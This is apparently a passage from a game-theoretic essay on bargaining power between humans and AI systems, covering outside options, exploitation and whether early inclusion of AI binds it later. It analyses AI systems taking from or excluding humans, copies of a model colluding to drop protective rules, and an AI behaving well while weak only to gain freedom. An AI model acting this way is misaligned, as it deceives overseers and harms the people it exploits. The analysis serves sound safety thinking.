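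To see what humans could still demand, suppose humans do the work and AI systems decide whether to share or take. If a human gets h by withdrawing, and h is above 1, AI systems can take rather than share in at most (3 − h)/2 of the rounds. People who could still produce food and electricity without AI would have a high h and could insist on reasonable terms, while people who depended on AI for both would have to accept much worse ones.

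If AI systems exploited humans, they would at least still need human work. As long as people maintain the data centres, for example, AI systems lose something by excluding them. If robots did that work, AI systems could refuse to deal with humans and lose nothing. The earlier argument that a lasting refusal needs a special motive would no longer apply, because it assumed the excluded side produced something valuable. Many wild animals are in this position now, as people don't exploit them but do take the land they live on.

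Being able to manage alone protects each side from bad terms, but it also reduces what each gains from dealing with the other. If the two sides produce 6 by working together and would get w and h on their own, the gain from cooperation is 6 − w − h. A society that made itself fully independent of AI would be harder to exploit, but it would also give AI systems less reason to keep the peace.

### Whether early inclusion would bind AI later

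One argument for including AI while it is weak is that it might include humans when it is strong. The folk theorem doesn't support this as a simple exchange, because which arrangements are stable after power shifts depends on what each side can do then, not on past generosity. But if several arrangements are stable, history may help select one. An AI that had always dealt with humans under contracts might continue to do so simply because everyone expected it to, as long as humans still had something to offer.

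In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an outside option protects a group that has given up power. The poor majority sets taxes as high as it usefully can, but the rich can move their assets into home production, which the state can't tax. If home production is 60 per cent as productive as the market, any tax above 40 per cent raises no revenue. The rich therefore keep part of their income even if the poor feel no gratitude towards them. Humans who shared power with AI would similarly need to keep something that AI systems could not take, or could not use without human help.

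Humans could protect an AI too weak to withhold its work by enforcing a rule among themselves. If humans had nothing useful to withhold, AI systems could protect them in the same way. But each AI system would get more if they all dropped the rule, and copies of one model might easily agree to do that.

Mossakowski and Grass also think that humans will be unable to enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses them. They hope to rely instead on norms that AI systems hold as their own. They compare developing AI to raising a child, and propose that developers start with strong guidance and gradually let a system make more decisions as it shows that it is cooperative. They expect systems that hold such norms to deceive people less and handle unfamiliar situations better, and researchers could test this.

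Those tests would leave a problem that the comparison with a child obscures. An AI that expects more freedom in return for good behaviour has a reason to behave well whatever its norms are, so its conduct while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong. Early inclusion would also raise its w sooner by giving it wealth and allies. If the AI has adopted the norms, humans gain a partner that will treat them fairly without being forced to, but otherwise they have brought forward the shift in power.
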